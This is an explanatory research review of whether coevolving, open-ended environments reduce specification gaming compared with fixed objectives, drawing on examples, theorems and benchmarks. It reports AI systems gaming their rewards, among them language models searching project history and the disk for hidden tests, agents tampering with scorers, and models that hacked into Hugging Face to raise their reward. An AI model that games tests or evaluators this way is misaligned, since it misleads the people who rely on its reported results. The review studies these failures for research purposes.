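# Whether open-ended, coevolving environments reduce specification gaming compared with fixed objectives

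## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that scores highly on a stated objective in a way the objective's designer did not intend. It appears wherever programs are optimised for a numerical score, as in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, and evolutionary computation, where a fitness function determines which candidate programs or designs reproduce. The usual remedy is to write a better score. Some researchers in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software, have suggested the more radical step of abandoning fixed scores and letting objectives arise from an environment whose inhabitants keep adapting to one another.

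*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes the standard example of gaming under a fixed score. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players want to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers who trained an agent on the game assumed that its score would reflect the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle repeatedly, timing each lap to knock over three targets as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, the agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

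### Loopholes in the reward and in the environment

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the behaviour as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. It includes the choice of training environment in the specification, along with the reward, so either can contain a loophole. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sorts its cases by where the loophole is.

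In one example of a flawed reward, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. In an example of a flawed environment, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's faulty physics allowed. Dharna and colleagues concede that the boundary between the two is fuzzy. CoastRunners is close to it, since the same scoring rule would probably not have led to endless circling on a track without a lagoon. Fixing one kind of flaw can also lead agents to exploit the other. In a benchmark built on the strategy game StarCraft II, agents earned reward for damaging enemy units, including their shields, which grow back, so they let the shields recover and attacked again. After the designers patched that exploit,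 the agents broke the simulator itself.

Evolutionary search with a hand-written evaluator (the test, model or judge that turns behaviour into a score) still often produces specification gaming. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite code and a program scores the results. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, one user describes how the system defined its own list type and changed what "length" meant. Reward hacks remained common even though a separate critique agent checked each experiment for known loopholes before it ran.

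Goal misgeneralization is a different failure, in which a learner competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations even though its training reward was correct. Suppose OpenAI had rewarded the boat only for winning, and every training course had run clockwise. A boat that had learned to keep to the right might win every race and then fail on the first anticlockwise course. The reward had no loophole, but the training courses never separated winning from keeping right. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, also treats failure in unfamiliar situations as a separate problem from reward hacking. The distinction matters because varied training is an obvious treatment for misgeneralization. If agents trained in changing environments do better on unseen courses, the experiment may show only that they misgeneralize less, not that they game specifications less.

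### Words for objectives that change

A fixed objective is a reward or fitness function that stays the same, along with its tests and environments, while the learner improves. It is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates one limit of fixed objectives with a solitary version of Go. The player places black stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround as much territory as possible. The best strategy is to line the edge with stones, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent with white stones turns this into a game that has occupied people for millennia.

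Two learners at that board are coevolving, because the success of each depends on another who is also adapting. Each has relative fitness, which is success measured against current opponents rather than an outside standard, so both can improve for years without either winning more often. Each new strategy by one learner creates a new problem for the other. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum, because the learners set the lessons for one another and nobody designs them. A single program can generate such a sequence through self-play, which is training against copies or earlier versions of itself.

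Open-endedness is the capacity of a process to keep producing new and learnable behaviours or artefacts without a final goal. Coevolution does not guarantee it. Leibo and colleagues point out that in games resembling rock-paper-scissors, rivals can cycle through the same few strategies forever. Researchers also disagree about how to recognise open-endedness. *Intrinsic evolution and open-endedness*, a short undated note, lists selection, reproduction, novelty, adaptation and rising diversity or complexity among the published criteria, and suggests that the term may be a "suitcase word", one with many different meanings. It also mentions a 2019 system by Arend Hintze that met the technical definitions but was rather boring.

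### The claim and the people who come near it

In its strongest form, the claim is that objectives arising from a rich, changing ecology resist gaming in a way that no hand-written fitness function can. One argument is that a changing environment makes memorised exploits useless. The boat's circuit worked because three targets in one lagoon reappeared on a regular schedule, and it would be worthless on a course that changed with every race. Adapting opponents add to the difficulty. A trick that works only because nobody counters it stops working once rivals learn how, and in a contest for finishing places a circling boat loses to any boat that finishes. The boldest argument is that where organisms or programs persist simply because they copy themselves, no formula converts behaviour into a score, so there is no written rule to exploit.

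These are good arguments, but they don't support the whole claim. Changing the course removes tricks that depend on one course, but a bug in the boat's physics works on every course, so variety would favour exploiting it. Opponents penalise only behaviour that loses to them. The argument from survival is partly true by definition, since nothing can game an objective that nobody has stated, but an engineer who wanted a robot that walks could still end up without one.

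*Carle's Game* (Davis, 2021) comes closest to stating the claim in print. It says that evolutionary methods game their rewards just as reinforcement learning does, citing simulated creatures that were supposed to travel forward but instead grew very tall and fell over. It adds that a more open-ended approach can, "at least in principle", limit the part of a reward function that is open to exploitation. The undated note on intrinsic evolution similarly calls evolution strategies vulnerable to gaming, and it describes intrinsic evolution, where selection emerges from the same system that undergoes it, as promising. The note appears under the account name that Davis used for the code of *Carle's Game*, so both texts may be by the same person. Neither reports an experiment in which gaming decreased.

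Davis's own agents gamed their reward. They acted in a world of cellular automata, grids of cells that switch on and off by simple local rules. Davis rewarded them for moving the centre of mass of the live cells, hoping they would learn to make gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid. Some agents instead wiped the whole board, which immediately shifted the centre of mass to the middle. Others produced a wave of live cells or kept up a chaotic boundary. The simulator can run 262,144 different sets of rules, but this experiment used only one of them and one formula for speed. It shows that placing a written reward in a rich world does not make it safer, but it did not test what would happen if the world or the reward kept changing.

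*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) argues for dropping objectives altogether because they can be deceptive, which is a different problem from specification gaming. A deceptive objective rewards steps that lead to a dead end. For example, someone with two fingers stuck in a Chinese finger trap makes no progress by pulling them apart, because the way out begins with pushing them together. In such a problem, the right outcome still has the highest score but the search never reaches it, whereas in specification gaming a wrong outcome has the highest score. The paper's alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and favours behaviour that differs from earlier behaviour. In a deceptive maze, it reached the goal in significantly fewer evaluations than a search that rewarded getting closer. This is strong evidence about deception but little evidence about specification gaming, because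 an agent can game a novelty score too. Dharna and colleagues retell the case of an agent that was rewarded for unfamiliar screens in Pokémon Red and stayed in a spot with animated water and flowers.

Lehman and Stanley are lukewarm on coevolution. They describe it as an attempt to overcome the limits of a static fitness function through an arms race, but list several ways the race tends to fail: it stalls at a mediocre stable state, it cycles, or one side gets so far ahead that the other can no longer learn from it.

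Leibo and colleagues want autocurricula for yet another reason. Building enough new environments to keep learners busy takes a lot of labour, which they call the "problem problem", and learners that challenge one another might supply the problems without that labour. Their work is not about gaming, but in a passage on how reputation might sustain cooperation, they expect the new mechanism to create new ways to cheat, since agents could falsely inflate their reputations.

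Some researchers defend outright a narrower version of the claim, about evaluators only. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) train language models on writing and roleplay, tasks without checkable answers. They argue that even a comprehensive fixed reward system cannot stay reliable while a model optimises against it, so it must evolve during training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the same diagnosis but warns that the model and evaluator may adapt to each other and settle on a form of gaming that is merely better hidden.

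### Four things that can change

The papers describe several kinds of change. An environment can vary the opponents, the tasks, the evaluator or the conditions of survival while the rest stays fixed, and any fixed part can still contain a loophole.

| What changes | What happens in training | What usually stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | The learner meets rivals that are learning too, or earlier versions of itself | The rules, the definition of a win, the simulator |
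| Tasks | An algorithm keeps choosing or building new levels, courses or problems, sometimes by regret, the learner's shortfall from the best possible return | The reward within each task, the rule for picking tasks |
| Evaluator | Designers or another program revise the test, reward model or judge | The data or judgement that guides the revisions |
| Conditions of survival | Programs persist if they copy themselves in competition with others, as in the artificial worlds Tierra and Avida | The instruction set or physics of the world, the supply of resources |

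How much protection a change gives depends on which parts of the task still rely on the designer's written specification. In Go, the rules decide who has won, and winning is what the designer wants, so learning opponents leave hardly any gap between score and intention. Krakovna and colleagues use AlphaGo's Move 37, which astonished professional players in 2016, as their example of surprising behaviour under a correct specification. But new opponents don't remove bugs from a physics simulator, and agents that played simulated hide-and-seek against each other found some.

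### A fair comparison

To test the claim directly, experimenters can train two groups of learners with the same total computing budget. One group has a fixed objective, while the other has one of the four things change. The experimenters then compare each group's training score with an independent measure of the intended result that isn't used in training or selection.

Let S be the training score and M the independent measure, each as a fraction of what human players achieve. For the boat, S was about 1.2. If M is the number of races finished, a boat that stays in the lagoon has an M of 0, so the gap S − M is about 1.2. If the claim is right, the gap should be smaller when the environment changes. The claim should also require M to be at least as high, because an agent that learns nothing has no gap. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit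 that a poorer one misses, which can leave the poorer one closer to the intended behaviour. Likewise, a changing environment that merely slowed learning would look safe only because the agent had learned too little to find the exploit.

Relative fitness makes the calculation harder. An agent in self-play wins about half its games against its own copies whether it is mastering the game or perfecting a trick, so S gives almost no information about which it is doing. Researchers then have to rely on M, which they can measure by testing the agent against outside opponents, testing it on tasks it never saw, or counting wins achieved by means the designers would reject.

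Tests should also count attempts at gaming, not just successes. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave language models hard programming problems in an environment from which the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to obtain it, first by searching the project's history for the official fix, then by looking through the version-control files or searching the disk for hidden tests. The environment would have seemed to eliminate gaming if only successes had been counted.

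Equal computing budgets are hard to arrange, because opponents, new tasks and new evaluators all take computation to produce. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026), a recent Google DeepMind system, shows both this difficulty and a good way to build an outside measure. It evolves a population of reward functions, each paired with a policy trained on it, and selects these pairs by relative fitness. F[k, i] is the performance of policy k under reward i. Pair i survives a generation only if F[i, i] is the highest value that any policy in the population reaches under reward i and also beats random play. Language models then propose new rewards based on the survivors.

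Bolouri and colleagues fixed ten test tasks for a card-handling environment before evolution began. They then trained a controller to switch among a library of 15 frozen policies from the final population. After 10,000 episodes of practice, the controller reached a win rate of 0.617 against policies that had trained from scratch on the test task for 20,000 episodes. Libraries from two simpler versions of the method reached 0.533 and 0.467. The test tasks are an independent measure because they had no influence on which rewards survived. But the episode counts leave out the computation used to evolve the library, total computation differed between the methods, and the tasks measured how reusable the skills were, not whether any policy had gamed its reward. The researchers also warn that objectives generated in this way could exploit flaws in evaluation outside controlled simulations.

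### What each kind of evidence can show

Few studies meet that standard in full, so much of the case has to rest on other kinds of evidence. A theorem can establish that gaming is impossible, or unavoidable, for every system that meets its assumptions, including systems nobody has built. It does not cover systems that fall outside those assumptions. For example, a guarantee about players at equilibrium does not apply to a training run that never reaches equilibrium. Controlled comparisons can show that changing the environment caused a difference in gaming, though strictly only for the learners, tasks and budgets in the experiment.

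Case reports can show that gaming occurs, but not how common it is. One well-documented exploit by coevolving agents is enough to refute the claim that coevolution rules out gaming. In adversarial tests, researchers freeze an agent after training and search for opponents or inputs that defeat it. This can expose weaknesses that the agent's training partners never probed. A defeat does not prove gaming, since the agent may be less skilled than it looked. A fair comparison of changing and fixed environments also requires equally determined attacks on agents trained in each.

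Collections of anecdotes need particular care because they are vivid and often cited. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples by 2020. Dharna and colleagues present 26, of which 16 are new accounts from the scientists involved. The compilers chose these cases because they were surprising or instructive, and nobody recorded how many training runs went as intended, so we can't compute a rate from them. Many cases probably go unreported too. Lehman describes a usual routine in evolutionary computation in which an intuitive fitness function produces something absurd, the experimenter patches the function, perhaps several times, and the published paper describes only the version that worked. Counting how many anecdotes involve fixed objectives doesn't help either, because most training uses fixed objectives, so most anecdotes would come from them even if changing environments were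 just as easy to game.

Rates of gaming come from benchmarks that test many models in the same situations, and these show that gaming persists. In December 2026 the AI safety firm Gray Swan published results for agents in 25 scenarios, some of which offered a chance to tamper with the scorer or to reach a goal in a way that defeated its purpose. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8 percent of its tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8 percent. The size of this gap suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal, but the results do not show which choices.

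*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) comes closer to identifying a cause. It compares four pairs of openly available models, where the second model in each pair is the first after further training that included reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed its tasks more often, by 32 to 170 percent in relative terms. Some of that rise may reflect skill, since the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough into a task to cheat on it. The comparison isolates the effect of more optimisation, in training that relied largely on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. It does not test training in which the opponents, tasks or evaluator adapt to the model.

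## Theory: what a changing objective can and cannot guarantee

The strongest theoretical support for the claim concerns training on changing tasks. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares training on a fixed mix of tasks with training on tasks that an adversary selects to expose the learner's weaknesses. It proves that a learner trained on the fixed mix can end up pursuing the wrong goal, and that training on the adversary's tasks prevents this under ideal conditions. However, the theorems concern goal misgeneralization, and they protect against specification gaming only if the reward is already correct.

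### The mouse and the adversary

In their main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese. It is rewarded for reaching the cheese, which is what the designer wants, but in nearly all the training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner. A mouse that has learned only to go to that corner will do well in training and badly when the cheese is somewhere else.

A policy is the rule by which the mouse chooses its moves. Let V(π, θ) be the reward that policy π can expect in maze θ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the maximum expected value, meaning the highest average of V over a fixed distribution of mazes. The alternative uses regret, the gap between a policy and the best possible policy in the same maze:

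G(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

The adversary picks the mazes where the current policy's regret is highest, and the learner looks for the policy with the lowest maximum regret. This objective is called minimax expected regret.

Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of the training mazes. A policy gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for missing it, and training stops once the policy is within 0.02 of the best possible result. Three policies then compare as follows.

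| Policy | Average reward on the fixed mazes | Highest regret in any maze |
|---|---|---|
| Always reach the cheese | 1.000 | 0 |
| Head for the cheese, but fail 1.5 percent of the time | 0.985 | 0.015 |
| Go to the corner | 0.990 | 1 |

On the fixed mazes, the corner policy earns 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. This is above the threshold of 0.98, so training may stop there. It is also more than the clumsy mouse earns by heading for the cheese, which is 0.985. The corner policy fails against the adversary, which shows it only mazes with the cheese elsewhere. In those mazes it earns 0 and a better policy earns 1. The clumsy mouse passes because its regret is below 0.02 in every maze. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90 percent of the mazes the mice meet after training, the corner policy earns 0.1 and the clumsy mouse still earns 0.985.

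Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general version. Let α be the share of training tasks in which the right and wrong goals call for different behaviour, and ε the shortfall that training tolerates. If α is no larger than ε, some policy that pursues the wrong goal will pass. This shows only that training could stop at such a policy. The policy a real learner reaches depends on what is easy for it to learn. In this example, more exact training on the fixed mazes would also solve the problem, because the corner policy would fail at a tolerance of 0.005.

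The guarantee for minimax regret has a short proof. A policy that can see the whole maze can in principle be optimal in every maze, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within ε of that minimum, the policy's regret is at most ε on any later selection of mazes. Conversely, any policy whose regret stays within ε under every possible mix of mazes is a minimax-regret policy to within ε.

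The bound is weaker if the adversary is imperfect or the mouse cannot see everything. Suppose the cheese is hidden in one of two places and the mouse has time to visit only one. Its best strategy is to choose at random, which leaves a regret of 0.5, so the guarantee allows a regret of 0.5 + ε.

The adversary also has to maximise regret, not just minimise reward. An adversary that minimised reward could choose a maze where walls seal off the cheese. Every policy earns 0 in such a maze, so the mouse would learn nothing from it. Regret there is also 0, so a regret-maximising adversary has no reason to choose it.

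### When the reward is wrong

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the learner can train on the unusual tasks the adversary finds, and that the reward is correct in those tasks. They acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly such cases. Their training experiments broadly favoured minimax regret, but all of them used a correct reward.

Suppose instead that a faulty sensor gives a reward of 0.8 for cheese and 1 for a yellow sponge, which appears in 1 percent of the mazes. A mouse that always goes to the cheese averages 0.8. The best possible average on the fixed mazes is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.802, so this mouse is only 0.002 short and passes. The adversary would keep showing the mouse mazes with sponges, where its regret is 0.2, until the mouse learned to prefer the sponge.

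The theorem still guarantees nearly the highest possible reward, as written, in every maze, but earning that reward now includes going to the sponge. Training against an adversary therefore makes a rare flaw in the reward matter more, by the same mechanism that corrects the corner policy. In CoastRunners, an adversary that chose courses by regret in the game's points would tend to pick courses with lagoons, because an agent that simply races scores furthest below the maximum on those.

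### Replacing one proxy with another

If the reward has a flaw, designers can change the reward itself during training. Whether that helps depends on how the new version relates to what they want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, provide a precise way to check. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some pair of policies exists that the two rank in opposite orders:

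J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected total reward under the two reward functions. Switching from one policy to the other then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The definition covers anything optimisation could do, however unlikely.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot can only clean a room fully or leave it alone, a proxy that rewards just the attic and bedroom is unhackable. It omits the kitchen but never ranks a worse result above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms.

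Skalse and colleagues point out that unhackability is not transitive. A designer who revises a reward in steps therefore needs to check each version against the true reward, not just against the previous version. Suppose a designer replaces the attic-and-bedroom proxy with the attic-only proxy. The two never rank a pair of outcomes in opposite orders, so comparing them would reveal no problem. Yet the new proxy is hackable relative to the owner's true reward, while the old one was not.

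The condition for a proxy to be unhackable is stricter if the robot can act at random. Skalse and colleagues proved that the proxy must then rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two is constant. Even the attic-and-bedroom proxy is then hackable. A robot that cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, scores 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.5 scores lower on the proxy (0.5) but higher on the true reward (1.5).

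In this strict sense, replacing one imperfect proxy with another never produces a safe one. But Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the standard is very demanding, and a hackable proxy may still work well under limited optimisation. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect rewards by hand for nine settings and found that optimising them led to hacking in five.

Frequent switching can help when the robot cannot tell which proxy is in force. Expected reward is linear in the reward function, so the robot then does best by maximising the average of the proxies. If the owner picks one of the three rooms at random each day and rewards only that room, the average weights all three equally. This matches the true reward, even though each day's proxy is hackable alone. If the owner only picks the attic or the bedroom, the average always omits the kitchen. Switching cancels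 errors that differ between proxies but not errors they share. It also stops working if the robot can tell which room counts today, since it then has no reason to clean the others.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang, 2021) makes a better case for revising the objective. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of a world with limited resources, but the agent's reward covers only some of them. Under certain conditions, optimising this incomplete reward indefinitely drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. Letting the person update the reward over time can lead to a better result. For example, the robot's owner can notice a filthy kitchen and add cleanliness to the reward, which supplies information the original proxy lacked. New opponents or randomly generated tasks also change the training, but they don't provide information about what the owner values.

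Even a well-informed revision of the objective may be too small to change what the agent does. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent whose real goal gives a large reward M and then leaves it in an ordinary state for a very long time. The proxy mistakenly adds a little reward to an intermediate step, and the agent can receive an average of M/20 per time step by staying there. Suppose each visit to the real goal takes 1,000 time steps, so pursuing it yields about M/1,000 per step. If a designer halved the error, the agent would still stay at the intermediate step, because the M/40 it receives there exceeds M/1,000.

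### What winning measures

Coevolution changes a learner's objective without anyone rewriting the reward. The mathematics is clearest for symmetric zero-sum games, in which two players have the same options and one player's gain is the other's loss. If φ(a, b) is the payoff to player a against player b, then φ(a, b) = −φ(b, a), so φ(a, a) = 0. This is why the win rate in self-play stays near 50 percent.

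Rock-paper-scissors shows how learners can keep beating their predecessors without improving. A learner that starts with rock and trains against its latest version will switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, and each version will always beat the one before it.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi et al., 2019) splits these games into a transitive and a cyclic component. In the transitive component, each player has a rating f and the payoff is φ(a, b) = f(a) − f(b), so beating a stronger opponent is real progress. In the cyclic component, a player's gains against some opponents cancel its losses to others. One remedy for cycling is to train against a mixture of strategies instead of the latest one. Against equal proportions of rock, paper and scissors, every strategy has an expected payoff of zero, so a learner gains nothing by switching.

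Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) compare real games to spinning tops. They argue that in games such as Go and StarCraft II, cycles are common among middling players and become rarer among the strongest. A large and varied enough population of opponents should therefore help learners get past the middling level.

Solving the problem of cycles does not prevent specification gaming, because the rating f measures strength at the game as written. Suppose two boats compete in CoastRunners and the one with more points wins. A boat that circles in the lagoon beats one that finishes the race, and a boat that circles more efficiently beats both. This contest is purely transitive, so self-play could make steady progress, but only at gaming. If the first boat across the line wins instead, circling dies out, but ramming other boats may persist because it can help a boat win and the rule does not penalize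 it.

The mouse and its adversary also play a zero-sum game, but zero regret in a maze means that no policy could have earned more reward there. A learner that wins half its games against a copy of itself may still play badly. Low regret is therefore more informative than a steady win rate, but only about how well the learner does on the written reward.

### Is gaming inevitable?

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) argues that gaming persists under any training method as long as evaluation is finite. If this is right, a changing environment could alter the form of gaming but not remove it. The paper's model adapts a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure.

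In the model, an agent divides a limited amount of effort among N qualities of its output, but the evaluator covers only K of them. The designer gives quality i a weight of wᵢ, and the evaluator rewards it with a weight of rᵢ. The agent behaves as if its own weights were:

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality that the evaluator covers
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality that it does not cover

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent's behaviour is driven by the evaluation rather than by any of the designer's priorities it has absorbed. Wang and Huang prove that the agent generally puts too little effort into unrewarded qualities, and that the designer always gets less than the best achievable result.

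Suppose a coding agent has 10 units of effort to divide between correctness and readability. The designer values them equally, each quality is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluator rewards only correctness, with a weight of 1. The designer prefers an even split, which gives a total quality of about 4.47. If λ is 0.5, the agent spends 8 units on correctness and 2 on readability, and the total falls to 4.24, a loss of about 5 percent. If λ is 0.9, the split is roughly 9.9 to 0.1 and the loss is about 23 percent. Some distortion is inevitable under these premises, but it may be small. Distortion is also a broader category than specification gaming as most people use the term, because it includes correct code that is slightly hard to read, a much milder failure than a boat-racing agent that never finishes the race.

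Wang and Huang's proof depends on more than finite evaluation, though they describe their axioms as ones that no alignment researcher should find deniable. The axiom requires only that the evaluator compress N qualities into fewer numbers, whereas in their model some qualities earn no reward at all. An evaluator that reported only the sum of correctness and readability would satisfy the axiom, and an agent that maximised this sum would split its effort 5 and 5. The result of a game of Go is also a single number, and it can reflect every skill the designer cares about.

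They anticipate a version of this objection and reply that a single score controls only one direction in the space of qualities. That is true, but the designer's overall preference is also a single direction, and no distortion arises if the two match. The useful part of their result is therefore the conditional claim that the agent will tend to neglect something the designer values if the evaluator gives it no weight. Most real evaluators probably do leave something out, but that is an empirical judgement and doesn't follow from evaluation being finite.

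The proof also covers only a single period with a fixed evaluator. Wang and Huang leave repeated interaction to future work, although they hold that the result needs only incomplete coverage and a positive λ at any given time. Random checks seem to be an exception. Suppose the evaluator checks correctness on a random half of the tasks and readability on the rest, and the agent must divide its effort before it knows which check is coming. The evaluator checks only one of the two qualities on each task, but the expected rewards are equal, so the agent again splits its effort 5 and 5. Random checks fail if the agent can predict them, and they don't protect a quality that nobody has thought to check.

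Wang and Huang also predict that gaming will get worse as agents gain tools, which suggests a problem for open-ended environments. They assume that with T tools there are at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 qualities to evaluate, where α is the share of pairs of tools that interact in important ways. Suppose α is 0.1 and designers can evaluate two qualities per tool. With 10 tools there are about 15 qualities, and the designers can cover them all. With 100 tools they can cover about a third of the 595 qualities, and with 1,000 tools only 4 percent. If an environment kept producing new objects and partners to interact with, the number of qualities to evaluate might likewise grow faster than the number designers can cover.

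Counting qualities may exaggerate the danger, since many interactions matter little and one good measure of the outcome can reflect many of them. Wang and Huang propose giving the same model more tools and measuring the qualities that no evaluator rewards, but they report no results from this test. They also conjecture, with only a partial proof, that sufficiently capable agents will put effort into making their work harder to evaluate. If they are right, agents could do this faster than the designer can improve the evaluator during training.

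### Why variety might favour seeking reward

Another argument predicts that more varied training could make matters worse by teaching models to think about reward itself. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. The CoastRunners boat hacked its reward without seeking it, since it had no concept of reward. A coding model might seek reward without hacking it if it considered faking a test result, expected the grader to notice, and so solved the problem properly. Such a model behaves as intended under good oversight, but Meinke expects it to misbehave when it predicts that the grader is absent, hackable or imperfect.

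*Physics of RL* offers a toy model, meaning a deliberately simplified one, of how such reasoning could spread. It sorts every attempt at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. The expected reward in environment i is then:

pᵢsᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)lᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, sᵢ is the average reward such attempts earn, and lᵢ is the average reward other attempts earn. The quantity lᵢ is called the "local skill" because it comes from habits that work in one environment and may not transfer to the next. Training makes the more successful kind of attempt more common, and each skill improves faster the more often the learner uses it.

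In a single environment with p = 0.001, s = 0.6 and l = 0.4, reward-seeking attempts do better, so training raises p. But 999 of every 1,000 attempts practise the local skill, so it tends to improve much faster. If it catches up before p has grown much, reward-seeking loses its advantage and stays rare.

Training in many environments can let reward-seeking take over before local skills catch up. Suppose that each environment passes a tenth of its push towards reward-seeking on to every other, and that local skills do not transfer. With 1,000 similar environments, the total push in each is 1 + 999 × 0.1, or about 101 times what it would be alone, while local skills improve no faster. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed for it to take over, and the relationship is close to a straight line on log-log axes. Simulations with up to 10,000 environments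 that differed in similarity and difficulty showed much the same pattern.

This result holds only if reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills do. *Physics of RL* describes several other assumptions as unrealistic, including the assumption that ordinary improvement at a task does not help reward-seeking attempts at the same task. One commenter on the post argued that thinking about the grader is itself a disadvantage, and that it shouldn't spread if it merely relies on the local skill in each environment. The same commenter pointed out that arithmetic, which is not reward-seeking, probably transfers very well too. This last objection is the most important, because variety favours whatever works widely, which could be an interest in the grader but could also be careful reasoning or a sound understanding of what users want.

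The mouse example has the same problem. Minimax regret rules out going to the corner, but a mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that seeks whatever its sensor rewards both have zero regret in every maze where the sensor is correct. They behave differently only where the sensor is wrong or missing. If such mazes never come up in training, the theorem gives no reason to expect one mouse over the other.

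Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety organisation Redwood Research, presents a fuller mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework measures the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. With computation fixed, adding environments leaves less practice in each, which puts specialised habits at a disadvantage. For example, a million attempts allow 100,000 in each of 10 environments but only 100 in each of 10,000. The researchers tested the framework on several kinds of reinforcement learning, so it has more empirical support than the toy model.

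Evidence on whether reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

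Meinke nevertheless believes that current models have largely converged on reward-seeking, citing an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get a high reward. Meinke argues that training had surely never rewarded that particular action, so the models must have generalised from a broader aim. However, a general habit of getting round obstacles might also explain the behaviour.

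The experiments on o3 and Olmo 3 changed the amount of reinforcement learning a model received but not its variety. *Physics of RL* outlines a more direct test of variety. Researchers would train a model to reason about reward occasionally, then apply reinforcement learning on different numbers of environments and see whether having more environments lets reward-seeking take over from a smaller starting share.

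## Simulated and natural ecologies without a written fitness function

Theorems about proxies and regret start from a written reward, but some artificial life researchers have built worlds without one, where programs persist if they can copy themselves. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares selection by a fitness function to horse breeding, where the breeder's goals decide which animals reproduce. It compares selection without a fitness function to nature, where organisms compete for limited resources and there is no target outcome. If a rich ecology prevents specification gaming, it should do so in these worlds.

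### Parasites in Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, the best-known of these worlds. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), Ray argues that selection by preset criteria can never be as creative as natural selection, because it doesn't let organisms invent their own fitness functions.

Tierra is a simulated computer whose memory holds 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with a single 80-instruction program that only copied itself. The program searches for the marker patterns at its two ends, subtracts one address from the other to find its own length, reserves a block of memory that long and copies itself there. The copy receives its own simulated processor. The processors take turns, so a program that needs fewer steps to copy itself can leave more offspring. When memory is about 80 percent full, a routine that Ray called the reaper starts deleting programs, usually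 the older ones first, although errors can get a program deleted sooner. Variation comes from random changes to the code, including about one flipped bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

A program in Tierra can write only to its own memory, but it can read and run any program's code, and parasites exploit this. In the original program, flipping one particular bit turns the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the program's end. The mutant then measures its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so its offspring lack the copying routine. To reproduce, each of these offspring searches the surrounding memory for the missing routine and runs a neighbour's. It has less code to copy than its host, so it spreads faster. Once hosts become scarce, most parasites are too far from a copying routine to reproduce, so they die off and the hosts recover.

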